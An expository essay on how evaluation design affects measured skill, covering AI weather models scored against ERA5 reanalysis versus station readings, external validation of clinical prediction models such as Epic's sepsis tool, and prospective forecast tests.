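The European Centre for Medium-Range Weather Forecasts (ECMWF) makes ERA5 with a version of its physics model, the Integrated Forecasting System (IFS). The model first predicts the weather over a 12-hour window. A procedure called 4D-Var then adjusts the starting conditions so that the model's run through the window fits the observations better, without moving too far from the original estimate. The result is a complete grid of temperature, wind, pressure and humidity values, at the surface and at many heights, with cells about 30 km wide.

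Values in a reanalysis are largely determined by observations where these are plentiful, and depend more on the model elsewhere. *WeatherReal* (Jin, Weyn and colleagues, 2024) compared ERA5 with 2023 readings from nearly 13,000 stations. The typical difference in temperature was under 2 °C in most regions but larger in high mountains, and it was often smaller where stations were dense. At 80% of stations, the daily temperature range was smaller in ERA5 than in the readings.

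Huawei trained Pangu-Weather, an early AI weather model, on ERA5 data from 1979 to 2017 and tested it on ERA5 data from 2018. The test year came after the training period, which makes this a temporal holdout, but it came from the same pipeline: the same physics model, assimilation procedure and grid produced the "observed" values for both periods. If ERA5 makes afternoons too cool, a model trained on it learns to forecast afternoons that are too cool, and the 2018 test counts those forecasts as accurate.

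Henn, Bretherton and colleagues (2026) use this design in *AIMIP Phase 1* to compare AI climate models, training on 1979 to 2014 and testing on 2015 to 2024. They acknowledge that observations only weakly constrain some of ERA5's contents, including rainfall and certain climate trends. The design suits a comparison of models that all learned from the same data, but a close match to ERA5's rainfall is poor evidence that a model simulates real rainfall well.

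ERA5 can also leak a little information to a model that starts from it. 4D-Var fits a whole 12-hour window at once, so the model can benefit from readings taken after its start time, as Jin and colleagues point out. Operational versions of AI models avoid this by starting from ECMWF's *operational analysis*, its real-time estimate of current conditions.

Some evaluations need a gridded record. *ExtremePhysBench* (2026) tests whether AI models reproduce the physical structure of extreme weather, which requires complete three-dimensional fields that individual observations do not provide. Its scores measure how closely the models match the structures in ERA5, not how accurately they capture a tropical cyclone's real intensity or peak rainfall.

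### Seven AI models over India

Gupta, Sheshadri and Suri (2025), in *MAUSAM*, compared several records of the weather over the Indian subcontinent with forecasts from seven AI models: FourCastNet, its successor FourCastNet-SFNO, Pangu-Weather, GraphCast, GenCast, Aurora and AIFS. For 2022 forecasts of temperature and wind near the ground, they calculated the average size of the error against ERA5, ECMWF's physics forecasts and readings from 458 Indian weather stations.

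Forecast errors were 15% to 45% larger when measured against station readings than against the ERA5 reanalysis, and about twice as large for forecasts 15 days ahead. These figures are consistent only if the 15% to 45% range describes shorter forecasts.

The models also tended to score best against the data they were trained on. Most matched ERA5 more closely than any other record. Microsoft's Aurora, which was trained on many datasets, was closest to HRES, the high-resolution run of ECMWF's physics model. GraphCast, which was trained on ERA5 and then fine-tuned on HRES data, was closest to ERA5 for forecasts up to a day ahead and to HRES after that.

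Gupta and colleagues conclude that benchmarks based on reanalysis can overstate skill. That is correct for anyone who needs the temperature at a station, because forecast errors are larger against station readings than against reanalysis. It is less clear how much of the increase comes from models learning ERA5's faults.

### Why errors are larger at stations

Part of the increase may come from label error. For example, a model trained on ERA5 learns its overly narrow daily temperature range, and this error shows up only when forecasts are scored against station readings.

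Station readings also contain errors. Jin and colleagues found a humidity sensor that gave abnormal values from May to December, and a pressure record in which only 15% of the values were normal. Such faults raise the measured error of any forecast scored against those readings, whatever method produced it.

An accurate station can also disagree with an accurate grid value, because a cell 30 km wide may contain both a valley and a ridge. Coarse time steps can cause a similar mismatch. AIFS, ECMWF's AI model, gives values every six hours, and its forecasts for the Delhi heatwave of May 2022 missed the afternoon peaks and were 5 °C below the highest temperatures.

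This mismatch could account for a large part of the 15% to 45% even if the model has learned nothing wrong. Suppose a forecast typically misses the average temperature of a grid cell by 1.5 °C, and the station typically differs from that average by another 1.5 °C for unrelated reasons. Independent errors add as squares, so the typical error at the station is √(1.5² + 1.5²), or about 2.1 °C, which is 41% larger than the error for the grid cell.

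The same calculation does not explain the result at 15 days. If the forecast's own error grows to 4 °C and the mismatch stays at 1.5 °C, the total is 4.3 °C, an increase of only 7%. A fixed mismatch matters less as forecasts get worse, but Gupta and colleagues found that the relative gap grew. One possible reason is that station readings vary more than ERA5 does. A 15-day forecast adds little to the usual weather for the season, so its error depends mostly on how much the reference varies around that. For this to double the error, however, the stations would have to vary about twice as much as ERA5.

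### The physics model as a control

A physics model can show how much of an AI model's increase in error from ERA5 to station readings has nothing to do with training. Faulty instruments and the difference between a grid-cell average and a point measurement affect both models, but only the AI model was trained to reproduce ERA5. Suppose the AI model's error rises from 1.5 °C against ERA5 to 2.1 °C at stations, an increase of 40%. If the physics model's error rises from 1.6 °C to 2.2 °C, or 38%, almost all of the AI model's increase would have happened anyway. If the physics model's error rises only from 1.9 °C to 2.1 °C, the AI model is more accurate against ERA5 but no more accurate at stations.

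*MAUSAM* includes some of this information. Its main chart colours each AI model's error by how it compares with the average of ECMWF's physics ensemble, a set of forecasts from slightly different starting conditions. But the 15% to 45% range comes from comparing each AI model only with itself. The physics ensemble is also an imperfect control, since ERA5 comes from an older version of the same physics model and may share some of its biases.

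Kocsis and Baran (2026), in *AI and physics-based weather forecasting*, scored wind forecasts from the ensemble versions of IFS, a physics model, and AIFS, an AI model, at 9,246 stations between 13 September and 30 November 2025. Their main measure was the *continuous ranked probability score* (CRPS), which sums the Brier score over every possible wind speed. The AI ensemble's CRPS was about 4% worse than the physics ensemble's at all forecast lengths.

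Both ensembles did worse than a simple forecast built from each station's 50 most recent wind readings. So even a leading physics model loses a lot of accuracy when its grid values are used to forecast wind at a particular mast. This makes it more likely that much of the increase in *MAUSAM* had the same cause.

Kocsis and Baran then corrected both ensembles statistically, using the previous 60 days of forecasts and readings. When they fitted the correction separately at each station, the physics model was significantly better only for the first four days and on day 15. Most of the original difference was therefore a systematic error that local readings could remove. Kocsis and Baran suggest that grid size explains part of the difference, since the physics model's cells were about 9 km wide and the AI model's about 30 km.

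Even with a control, the result of a station test depends on the stations and the season. An earlier comparison by the AI ensemble's developers, using different stations and months, found that the ensemble outperformed the physics model in the tropics and most of the northern hemisphere. Kocsis and Baran also used no gridded reference, so their results do not show how much larger either model's error was against station readings than against gridded data.

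### Record heat in three records

In *Probabilistic AI models outperform numerical weather prediction models*, Wessel, Spuler and colleagues (2026) compared two AI ensembles from Google DeepMind, WeatherNext 2 and WeatherGen (the operational version of GenCast), with ECMWF's physics ensemble. They scored forecasts of 2022 land temperatures against two gridded datasets and station readings. In the gridded datasets, a temperature counted as a record if it exceeded the highest ERA5 value from 1979 to 2017 for the same grid cell, month and hour.

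The table shows how much the AI models improved on the physics ensemble's Brier score when forecasting whether a record would be broken. The 72-hour forecasts were for midnight UTC, when it is night over most land, and the 84-hour forecasts were for noon UTC.

| Record of what happened | 72 hours ahead | 84 hours ahead |
|---|---|---|
| Operational analysis | WeatherNext 2: 24%; WeatherGen: 21% | Both AI models better |
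| ERA5 | Both AI models worse | Both AI models better |
| 5,778 stations | WeatherNext 2: 10%; WeatherGen: 7% | WeatherNext 2: 19%; WeatherGen: 16% |

The AI models still lead at the stations, but at 72 hours their lead is less than half as large as it is against the operational analysis. Against ERA5, they have no lead at 72 hours. Their advantage also shrinks at stations when the measure is the share of records that a whole ensemble missed. Against the analysis, 39% to 45% of records were hotter than every forecast in the physics ensemble, compared with 9% to 17% for WeatherNext 2. At stations, the figures were 62% to 63% for the physics ensemble and 50% to 52% for the AI models. Scoring only against the analysis would therefore understate how often the AI ensembles miss records measured at stations.

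The two gridded datasets often disagree about whether a record was broken. ERA5 contains 622,799 record-breaking cases for 2022 and the analysis contains 795,818. Only 317,268 cases appear in both, although many of the others have a match in the other dataset on a nearby day or in a neighbouring cell. The analysis uses a finer grid, about 9 km compared with 31 km for ERA5, and shows many more records over mountains and along coasts.

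The analysis can exceed an old ERA5 maximum simply because it resolves a warm valley that ERA5 averages away. A model trained on the analysis can learn to forecast this difference. Wessel and colleagues traced most of the AI models' deficit on ERA5 to records that existed only in the analysis. The AI models had given those records higher probabilities than the physics ensemble had, which helped their scores on the analysis but counted as false alarms on ERA5. For the station test, the team took the thresholds from each station's own history, so the difference between the datasets could not create records.

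GenCast's original version, trained only on ERA5, showed the opposite pattern in forecasts for 2020. It clearly beat the physics ensemble when scored against ERA5 but came last when scored against the analysis. However, the two versions of GenCast differ in more than their training data. One starts its forecasts from ERA5 and the other from the analysis, and they were tested on different years.

A statistical correction to the physics ensemble gives a cleaner comparison. Wessel and colleagues fitted the same kind of correction once to the analysis and once to ERA5, then scored both versions on ERA5 for all temperatures, not just record-breaking ones. The version fitted to the analysis did no better than the uncorrected ensemble. The version fitted to ERA5 beat both operational AI models. Both versions used the same physics forecasts, so changing the dataset used for fitting was enough to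 change the ranking.

The fall from 24% to 10% should not be attributed entirely to an advantage from shared data, because station faults and local differences can also lower the percentage. Suppose the physics ensemble has a Brier score of 0.0100 on the analysis and the AI model 0.0076, a 24% improvement. If station faults and local differences add 0.0140 to both, the scores become 0.0240 and 0.0216. The difference between the models is unchanged, but the improvement is now 10%. The two comparisons also cover different places. On the analysis, WeatherNext 2's advantage was above 30% in Asia and much smaller in Africa, so an average over unevenly spread stations would not match an average over the world's land even if the labels were identical.

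Wessel and colleagues consider the analysis more reliable than ERA5 because it has a finer grid, a newer physics model and more observations. They also calculated scores that treat the disagreement between the two records as random error, and the AI models scored best whichever record was assumed to be true. These results cover one variable in one year, and the physics ensemble has since moved to a finer grid.

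### How independent the stations are

ECMWF uses readings from these stations to make both ERA5 and the operational analysis. A forecast starts days before the reading it is scored against, so that reading is not used to make the forecast. But the stations helped produce the values that the AI models learned from, and a persistent fault at one station can affect both the training data and the test. The station comparison is therefore only partly independent. It replaces the physics model's estimate with the instrument's reading but still relies on many of the same underlying observations.

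Cleaning can make station readings even less independent of reanalysis. Jin and colleagues look for faulty readings partly by checking how far they are from ERA5. When tropical storm Talim passed Zhanjiang in southern China in July 2023, the pressure there fell to about 975 hectopascals. The check flagged this correct reading as an error because it differed from ERA5's value by 10 hectopascals. The team added a rule that restores such readings when the pressure falls and rises smoothly around them. Without it, the cleaned data would have lost some of the extremes on which ERA5 is least accurate.

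India's rain gauges are more independent of ERA5, because ERA5 takes in no rainfall measurements from India. Gupta and colleagues compared the gauges with day-ahead forecasts from GraphCast, AIFS and GenCast. The forecasts had nearly the same mix of light and heavy rain as ERA5, but compared with the gauges in 2024, they had too much light rain and too little moderate and heavy rain. The gauge data are averages on a grid as fine as the models' own, which removes much of the mismatch between a grid-cell average and a reading at a single point. Gauges also tend to catch too little rain in strong wind, which would make the shortfall in heavy rain look smaller than it is. The rainfall results are better evidence that the models learned ERA5's errors than the temperature and wind results are, but this comparison also lacks a physics model as a control.

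### Changing the reference or changing the metric

Studies of extreme weather often differ in both reference data and metric, so their disagreements are hard to interpret. Two 2026 papers with overlapping authors each keep one of these factors nearly fixed.

Biegert, Allen and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Fair Comparisons of AI- and Physics-Based Weather Models for Extreme Events*, used the same metric to score forecasts against two gridded references, ERA5 and the operational analysis. They converted each model's single-valued forecasts into probabilities based on what had happened after higher and lower forecasts, then scored those probabilities for extreme values. Against ERA5, GraphCast beat HRES for records of every kind they tested, including heat, cold, wind and rain. Results against the operational analysis were broadly consistent with these for the models and variables included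 in both comparisons.

This seems to conflict with the finding by Wessel and colleagues that ERA5 and the analysis can give opposite rankings. The conversion to probabilities probably explains much of the difference. The conversion fits each model's forecasts to the reference in use, so a model that is always one degree too warm relative to ERA5 isn't penalized. The grid was also much coarser, with cells 1.5 degrees wide instead of 0.25, and averaging over them removes most of the mountain detail on which the two references disagree. The team also replaced the versions of GraphCast and Pangu-Weather that start from ERA5 with ones that start from the analysis, so the reference wasn't the only thing that changed.

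The agreement therefore applies to how much information the forecasts contain, not to how accurate they are as issued. The conversion uses the outcomes of the test period, which no forecaster has in advance. A conversion fitted only to the years that define the records would give every new record a probability of zero, whichever model supplied the forecast. Agreement between ERA5 and the analysis also only weakly supports claims about real weather, because ECMWF makes both with versions of the same physics model.

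In *Can We Trust Evaluations of AI Weather Forecasts for Extremes?*, Biegert, Zhang and colleagues (2026) scored HRES and three AI models against the operational analysis for 2022, changing only the metric. HRES was generally best when they measured errors only in record-breaking cases, but worst at longer lead times when they used a squared-error measure that also penalises false alarms. On a metric based on converted probabilities, neither HRES nor the AI models were consistently ahead.

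The next table shows why. It gives the number of forecasts of each kind for every 100 heat records that occurred, calculated from the paper's error rates for all forecast lengths combined.

| Model | Records forecast correctly | Records missed | False alarms |
|---|---|---|---|
| HRES (physics) | 53 | 47 | 99 |
| GraphCast | 30 | 70 | 30 |
| Aurora | 27 | 73 | 11 |
| Pangu-Weather | 18 | 82 | 18 |

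HRES catches the most records but also raises by far the most false alarms. A metric computed only on days when a record fell ignores those false alarms and would reward a forecaster for always predicting extremes. The squared-error measure, by contrast, penalises a false alarm three times as heavily as a miss of the same size. The AI models forecast few records because they are trained to predict something close to the average of the possible outcomes, while HRES predicts one possible course of the weather. Once the team separated the information in the forecasts from such systematic errors, the models were generally similar, with Pangu-Weather the least informative.

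These results help to explain a dispute about record-breaking weather. Zhongwei Zhang, a co-author of this comparison, had earlier reported with other colleagues in *Science Advances* that physics models forecast such weather better than AI models. That study's main analysis scored the AI models against ERA5 and HRES against the operational analysis, but HRES also led when the researchers scored every model against the operational analysis. The later comparison reproduces that lead with the operational analysis as the common reference, but the lead disappears when the metric changes, so the metric is a more likely cause than the difference in references. Biegert and colleagues note that the operational analysis may slightly favour HRES because the two are closely connected, and suggest repeating the comparison at weather stations.

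## Clinical prediction models tested inside and outside their original data

Weather researchers can score one forecast against two records of the same day, but clinical researchers seldom have two independent records of the same patient. They usually test a model on different patients instead, from another trial or hospital. A lower score may then reflect differences between the two groups of patients as well as weaknesses in the model.

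### Five schizophrenia trials

Chekroud, Hawrilenko and colleagues (2024), in *Illusory generalizability of clinical prediction models*, used data on 1,513 patients from five trials of antipsychotic drugs. Two trials enrolled adults with chronic schizophrenia, and the other three enrolled adults in a first episode, older adults and teenagers. For each trial, the team built a model to predict whether a patient's main symptoms would be mild or absent after four weeks. They fitted each model to 217 predictors, including symptom ratings, psychiatric history and blood tests, using the elastic net, a form of regression that shrinks the weights of less useful predictors.

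They measured *balanced accuracy*, the average of the model's accuracy on patients in remission and its accuracy on the other patients. Guessing gives a balanced accuracy of 0.5.

| Patients used for the test | Average balanced accuracy | Range | Results above chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| The ones used to build the model | 0.72 | 0.66–0.77 | 5 of 5 |
| Held-back patients from the same trial (cross-validation) | 0.60 | 0.56–0.67 | 3 of 5 |
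| Patients in each of the other trials | 0.54 | 0.48–0.61 | 3 of 20 |
| Patients in the fifth trial, after building on the other four | 0.54 | 0.50–0.58 | 2 of 5 |

Only the cross-validation score comes from a same-pipeline holdout. The team split each trial's patients into ten groups, built a model on nine and tested it on the tenth, and repeated this until every group had been the test group. They did this for ten different splits.

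The paper's abstract contrasts high accuracy within a trial with chance-level accuracy outside it, but the high figure, 0.72, is for patients the model had already seen. Accuracy fell to 0.60 in cross-validation within the original trial and to 0.54 outside it. A reader who mistook 0.72 for a holdout score would attribute the whole drop of 0.18 to the change of trial, which accounts for only 0.06. The 0.60 is probably a little too high, because the team used the same cross-validation to choose the best of 400 settings for each model.

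In *Why Validation Matters*, an earlier analysis of five antipsychotic trials, Chekroud (2018) also tried a plain holdout, building each model on half of a trial's patients and testing it on the other half. Balanced accuracy was 75% to 100% on the training patients but 48% to 61% on the held-out half, so an internal test was enough to show that these models had little skill. These figures are not comparable with those from 2024 because the outcome and predictors were different.

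The other trials in the 2024 study were only partly independent. They had new patients and protocols, but the drug company Janssen had funded all five trials, and all used the same symptom scale. Ordinary clinics would differ more from one another, so the models' failure across such similar trials suggests they may also fail elsewhere.

### Too many predictors

Hieronymus, Hieronymus and colleagues (2025), in *Predicting Remission in Schizophrenia Using Machine Learning*, proposed another reason for the failure. If a model has many predictors and few patients, some useless predictors will match the outcome by chance. The model gives them weight, which makes its predictions for new patients worse.

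The team had data on 4,634 patients from 18 trials, including the five that Chekroud and colleagues used. They kept 33 predictors: 30 symptom ratings from the start of the trial, age, sex, and whether the patient received a drug or a placebo. A combination of five statistical methods reached a balanced accuracy of 0.60 on other patients from the same trials when trained on 384 patients, and 0.63 when trained on 4,384.

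They then added columns of random numbers to match the size of the original predictor sets. With between 1,032 and 1,414 training patients, this lowered the elastic net's average score from 0.58 to 0.54 and a random forest's score from 0.61 to 0.53. The team had drawn training and test patients at random from all 18 trials, so differences between trials could not have caused these drops.

Chekroud and colleagues' models did fail in other trials, but their conclusion that such models are highly context-dependent is weaker, because using too many predictors could by itself have produced scores that low. Hieronymus and colleagues also found little sign that the trials differed in ways that mattered. When they left out each trial in turn, 16 of the 18 scores were within the 95% range for random groups of patients, and one would be expected to fall outside by chance.

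The reply has weaknesses too. Replacing 184 predictors with random numbers is a worst case, since some of those predictors may have been useful. All five of the original elastic-net results fit the simulations both with and without the random numbers, so only the random-forest results support the new explanation. The team also chose the 33 predictors partly because they had shown promise in earlier analyses, and if those analyses used the same patients, the scores within the 18 trials are slightly too high.

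Chekroud and colleagues got 0.60 within a trial and 0.54 outside it. Excess predictors also don't explain this gap, because they should lower both scores. Choosing among 400 settings could explain some of it, and so could chance, since one trial had only 99 patients. Some predictors may also have worked in only one trial, which would be the context dependence the original paper proposed.

Neither study produced a model that doctors could use. Hieronymus and colleagues call their best results, 0.63 to 0.68, far from clinically useful. They suspect that part of the predictive skill is trivial, because patients who start close to the cut-off for remission are more likely to cross it.

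### Heart-disease models in 158 tests

Gulati, Upshaw and colleagues (2022), in *Generalizability of Cardiovascular Disease Clinical Prediction Models*, tested 104 published models on data from clinical trials that were not used to build them. Some models predicted outcomes after a heart attack or in heart failure, and others predicted the risk of heart disease in healthy people. Some models suited more than one trial, so there were 158 tests in total.

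The median AUC was 0.76 in the developers' data and 0.64 in the trials. In a typical test, the model lost 49% of its advantage over random guessing. The developers measured AUC on the same patients they used to build the model, so some of this loss may be due to overfitting that an ordinary holdout would also have revealed.

Calibration also got worse. The *calibration slope* is 1 when predicted risks are spread as widely as they should be, and below 1 when high predictions are too high and low ones too low. The median slope was 0.64. If a model with this slope is right about patients it gives a 10% risk, then about 21% of patients it gives a 30% risk will have the event, as will about 5% of those it gives a 3% risk.

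Part of the drop in AUC comes from the mix of patients rather than errors in the model. A model that relies on age can rank patients by risk more easily when they are aged 30 to 90 than when they are all between 65 and 75, and clinical trials often admit a narrow range of patients. To measure this effect, the team calculated the AUC that each model would have had in the trial if all its predicted risks had been exactly right. The median was 0.68. The team attributed the fall from the developers' AUC to this calculated AUC to the mix of patients, and any further fall to faults in the model.

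Gulati and colleagues attribute about half of the loss to the mix of patients. Calculating the share from the three medians would give two thirds, but the medians do not all cover the same tests and need not add up. *There is no such thing as a validated prediction model*, which shares two authors with the study, gives the share as one third. That figure seems to come from the gap between 0.64 and 0.68, but the study defines that gap as the part of the loss due to the model.

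The loss also depended on how similar the trial patients were to the original ones. Clinical experts compared each trial with the model's original data on features such as admission criteria and years of enrolment. When they found no important differences, the median AUC was 0.67 and the median calibration slope was 0.77. When they did find important differences, the medians were 0.62 and 0.59.

Gulati and colleagues also tested whether doctors would make better decisions with each model than by treating everyone or no one. The answer depends on the risk at which a doctor would start treatment. When that threshold equalled the average risk in the trial, only 8% of the models led to worse decisions. But 91% did so at some threshold between half and twice the average. Correcting each model's average prediction reduced this share to 73%, and correcting the slope as well reduced it to 53%. The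 team fitted these corrections to data from the same trials, so the improvements are probably somewhat overstated.

### The Epic sepsis model

Epic Systems sells electronic record software to hospitals. In 2018 it released a model that estimates each patient's risk of sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. Hundreds of American hospitals adopted the model. Epic reported an AUC between 0.76 and 0.83, based on data from three sites.

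Independent results were much worse. *A Systematic Review and Meta-analysis of Externally Validated Epic Clinical Decision Support* (Patel, Crusco and colleagues, 2026) reports a pooled AUC of 0.65 from three studies covering 11 sets of patients. In one of those studies, a 2021 test at the University of Michigan, the AUC was 0.63. At the alert threshold used there, the model caught a third of the patients with sepsis, and about one alert in eight was correct. In another study, the AUC ranged from 0.54 to 0.72 across nine hospitals in one network. The AUC was lowest at the two hospitals with the most sepsis.

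The model used antibiotic orders as a predictor, which was probably one of its faults. Doctors order antibiotics when they already suspect an infection, so the model could score well by reflecting their decisions, which doesn't help a doctor who hasn't noticed anything yet. Epic had also used an outcome label that did not follow clinical criteria for sepsis.

Epic reported an AUC of 0.83 to 0.86 at three sites for the redesigned version it released in 2022, and this time an independent test found similar results. Wong, Currey and colleagues (2026), in *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, followed 227,091 hospital encounters in four health systems and found AUCs from 0.82 to 0.92. The old version, running silently on the same encounters, had AUCs from 0.65 to 0.84. It did better here than in most earlier tests, so comparing the new version's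 AUCs with the old pooled figure of 0.65 would exaggerate the improvement.

However, all four health systems had tuned the new version on their own past patients' records before switching it on. Each tuned model was therefore tested on a temporal holdout from the hospital system that supplied its tuning data, although the researchers applied their own definition of sepsis. The results support Epic's model combined with local tuning, and Wong and colleagues say they cannot judge the model without that tuning.

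Patient selection and labeling also complicate the result. On Epic's advice, the researchers excluded patients who developed sepsis within the first hour and had no blood count yet, which removed 10% to 30% of sepsis cases, depending on the site. They counted a case as sepsis only if a doctor had ordered cultures and antibiotics, and the model's alerts could have prompted some of those orders. However, the overall rate of sepsis stayed close to its earlier level, which makes a large effect on the labels less likely.

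Despite the high AUC, most flagged patients did not have sepsis: when the threshold was set to catch 60% of sepsis cases, 13% to 26% of flagged patients had it. That threshold varied between sites from 14 to 37 out of 100, so a hospital that copied another's could miss many cases or face far more alerts. As of August 2025, 95 healthcare organisations with 731 hospitals were using the new version, and more than 100 organisations were still using the old one.

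### Are external scores always lower?

Some recent reviews seem to show that models do just as well on outside data. *Machine learning-based risk predictive models for diabetic kidney disease* (Li, Jin and colleagues, 2025) reports a pooled AUC of 0.839 in internal tests and 0.830 in external ones. *Prognostic Prediction Models for Ulcerative Colitis* (Bu, Sun and colleagues, 2025) reports 0.83 internally and 0.87 externally.

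These averages cover different sets of models. The kidney review pooled 81 models for the internal average and 13 for the external one. Suppose eight models have an internal AUC of 0.78 and two have 0.90, which gives an average of 0.804. If researchers test only the best two on external data and both fall to 0.81, the external average is slightly higher than the internal one, even though both models lost 0.09.

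Developers have good reason to test their best models on outside data, and they may not publish a bad result. When a study gave several results for the same model, Li and colleagues kept only the best, which could raise both averages. In the colitis review, the external figure came from only four studies, all of which the reviewers judged at high risk of bias. Bu and colleagues suggest that some of these studies predicted easier outcomes. The internal figure fell from 0.83 to 0.78 when they left out one small study. Only two studies gave both an internal and an external AUC with confidence intervals.

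Researchers need a model's scores both inside and outside its original data to measure how a change of setting affects its performance. Patel and colleagues report something close to this for six Epic tools.

| Epic tool | AUC reported by Epic | Independent AUC | Independent results |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deterioration on the ward | 0.80 | 0.79 | 15 |
| Sepsis, first version | 0.76–0.83 | 0.65 | 11 |
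| Unplanned readmission | 0.73 | 0.70 | 7 |
| Death within a year or less | 0.89 | 0.76 | 3 |
| Missed appointments | 0.77 | 0.62 | 2 |
| Death in intensive care | 0.90 | 0.89 | 1 |

All six independent figures are lower, but two of them by only 0.01. Results also vary widely around the averages. The deterioration tool scored 0.85 at one hospital and 0.63 in a group of COVID-19 patients. For the first sepsis model, *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis* (2026) cites external AUCs from 0.47, slightly worse than guessing, to 0.83, the top of Epic's own range. The end-of-life tool's results also varied with the patients studied. Two of its three independent studies included only cancer patients and found AUCs of 0.71 and 0.73, while the third, on people aged 65 or older, found 0.82.

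Models can also score higher on external data. The schizophrenia model that Hieronymus and colleagues built with 33 predictors scored 0.63 on held-back patients from the original 18 trials and 0.68 on three trials that were not used to build or tune it. Those three trials had no placebo group and fewer dropouts, which may have made outcomes easier to predict. *There is no such thing as a validated prediction model* describes a study of ovarian tumours in which every model had a higher AUC at specialist cancer centres than at other hospitals. A model developed at an ordinary hospital could therefore score higher when tested at a cancer centre, even if the model itself had not improved.

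Scores usually fall when a model moves to new data, but the size of the fall varies too much to predict for any one model. A hospital can't estimate local performance by subtracting 0.1 from a published internal AUC.

### How few models get an external test

Pairs of internal and external scores are scarce because most developers never test their models on outside data. *Machine learning models for identifying prediabetes* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 26 studies published up to August 2026. Of the 110 models in these studies, only one had undergone an independent external test. That model uses photographs of the retina to detect prediabetes, in which blood sugar is raised but not enough to count as diabetes. Its AUC was 0.746 in the internal test, 0.590 in one outside group of people, and 0.523 in another, where its performance was statistically indistinguishable from guessing.

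The figure of one in 110 somewhat overstates the shortage of external validation, because a single study often tries many algorithms on the same data. Counted by study, the figure is one in 26. The rate is higher in the kidney review (eight of 26 studies) and the colitis review (14 of 30). Gulati and colleagues cite their own earlier finding that about 60% of published heart-disease models had never been externally tested, and that most of the others had been tested only once.

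Lack of suitable data is one reason models go without external validation. Gulati and colleagues could match only 104 of 674 heart-disease models to a trial. Most often, a match failed because the trial had not recorded a variable the model needed. Models that rely on an unusual blood marker or questionnaire are therefore hard for others to check.

However, external data do not expose every fault. In three of the prediabetes studies, the model's predictors included a blood-sugar measurement that also helped define who had prediabetes. Such a model would look accurate in any hospital that used the same definition, because the measurement would partly determine the label there too. Researchers have to change the predictors or the label to fix this.

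### Two objections to asking for "an external validation"

In *There is no such thing as a validated prediction model*, Ben Van Calster and his co-authors reject the permanent label "externally valid" because patients and measurements vary so much between places and over time. They cite a model of hospital deaths from COVID-19 that researchers tested in 24 groups of patients from 16 countries. The average AUC was 0.77, and the range expected for a new group was 0.63 to 0.87. That is slightly wider than the range that an assumed standard deviation of 0.05 between hospitals would give. The expected range for calibration was far wider, with actual deaths between 0.23 and 1.89 times the number predicted.

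A model's predictions can also become less accurate over time. EuroSCORE predicts deaths after heart surgery. At the start of a study of British and Irish operations from 2001 to 2011, it predicted that 5.6% of patients would die, and 4.1% did. By the end it predicted 7.6%, and 2.8% died. Its AUC showed no steady decline over those years, so a hospital that monitored only the AUC would have missed the growing overprediction.

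Van Calster and colleagues therefore question journals that require every new model to come with an external validation. Developers can meet such a rule by finding one setting where the model does well and reporting only that result. The authors would rather see promising models tested in many places, and tested locally before each hospital uses them. They accept that good results in dozens of varied settings would be reassuring.

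The second objection, made by supporters of *targeted validation*, is that a model should be tested on data that represent the setting where people will use it. If a clinic in Leeds wants to use a model on its own patients, a result from Seoul, good or bad, is weak evidence of how well the model will work in Leeds. Chekroud and colleagues see some merit in this approach. They suggest that large mental-health systems could build a model, test it on later patients and use it within the same organisation, though they warn that it may fail elsewhere.

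This is a good argument about patients, but it is weaker for labels because a hospital's later records are usually labelled the same way as its earlier ones. A hospital that tested the first Epic model on its own records could have found a respectable score just because the model reacted to antibiotic orders. Using data from the intended setting, Wong and colleagues checked for this by also scoring only the predictions made up to the first sign that a doctor suspected sepsis, such as an order for antibiotics or a blood culture. Under this scoring, the new version's AUC dropped only slightly, to between 0.80 and 0.90, while the old version's performance fell below a moderate level.

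Testing a model elsewhere can also reveal what it relies on. If it works on one hospital's scanners but fails on another's with similar patients, it may be relying on something about the scanner, which would also make it unreliable at the first hospital after an equipment change. Still, a hospital that can run only one test should use its own recent patients and have someone check the outcomes independently.

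### When an internal test is enough

An internal test is enough to reject a model. Of the five models that Chekroud and colleagues built, two could be rejected because they did no better than chance on held-back patients from their own trials. An internal test can also be enough for a hospital that wants to use its own model on the same kinds of patients with the same equipment, if the test covers a large group of its most recent patients and staff have checked a sample of the recorded outcomes. The hospital still has to keep checking calibration, as EuroSCORE shows, and the test does not support selling the model to others.

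A random holdout is not enough if the way a hospital collects data could reveal the diagnosis. Van Calster and colleagues describe a model that detected hip fractures on X-rays with an AUC of 0.78 on a random holdout. When researchers matched test patients with and without fractures on age, sex and other personal characteristics, the AUC fell to 0.67. When they also matched on details such as the scanner and how urgently the doctor had ordered the X-ray, it fell to 0.52. The researchers found, without using outside data, that the model's apparent skill had come almost entirely from information about the patient and the hospital's routine.

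## Forecasts recorded before the outcome is known

Most of the tests described so far used outcomes recorded before the test began. In a *prospective test*, a team records its forecasts before the outcomes are known and scores them afterward.

### The steps, for the port insurer

The insurer's team first freezes the forecaster by fixing its model version, prompts, thresholds and code. The forecaster can still process new articles, as it would in normal use, but nobody changes how it processes them. If the language model runs on another company's servers, the team needs a version that the company will not alter during the test.

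Next, the team writes down the cases it will forecast, such as every insured port in every fortnight of the coming year, so that quiet weeks at small harbours count. It also records that outcomes will come from the harbour authorities' logs, what it will do if a log is missing, and which score, baseline and closing date it will use. A team that makes these choices later can pick the measure on which it did best, or stop on a day when it happens to be ahead.

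The team then publishes the forecasts with a date, or deposits them with someone outside the company. If it wants to keep them private, it can publish a cryptographic hash, a short code computed from the file of forecasts. Anyone who receives the file later can recompute the code to check that no forecast has changed.

The team then waits until the test ends to score its forecasts. Scoring early would bring back the selection bias of some backtests, because by June a question about whether something will close before December can only have resolved "yes". The team then reports every forecast it made.

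Recording forecasts before the outcome is known prevents the system from recalling the outcome, finding later news in search results or using records edited after the event. It also prevents the team from tuning the system on the outcomes. But if the system's own language model resolves the questions, the forecaster can still benefit from having learned that model's mistakes. Questions built from a few templates test only the skills those templates require. A forecaster that can see a betting market's price may also do well just by copying it.

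### Google Flu Trends

Google Flu Trends estimated flu levels in the United States from people's searches. The Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) publishes the share of doctor visits that are for flu-like illness, but with a delay of one to two weeks. Google's estimates therefore predicted numbers that the CDC had not yet published.

Jeremy Ginsberg and colleagues described the method in *Nature* in 2009. They took 50 million common search queries, measured how closely each one followed the CDC's figures in nine regions, and combined the best 45 into one model. They fitted the model to data from 2003 to 2007 and tested it on 42 later weeks they had held back. Its average correlation with the CDC's figures was 0.90 on the fitted data and 0.97 on the held-back weeks.

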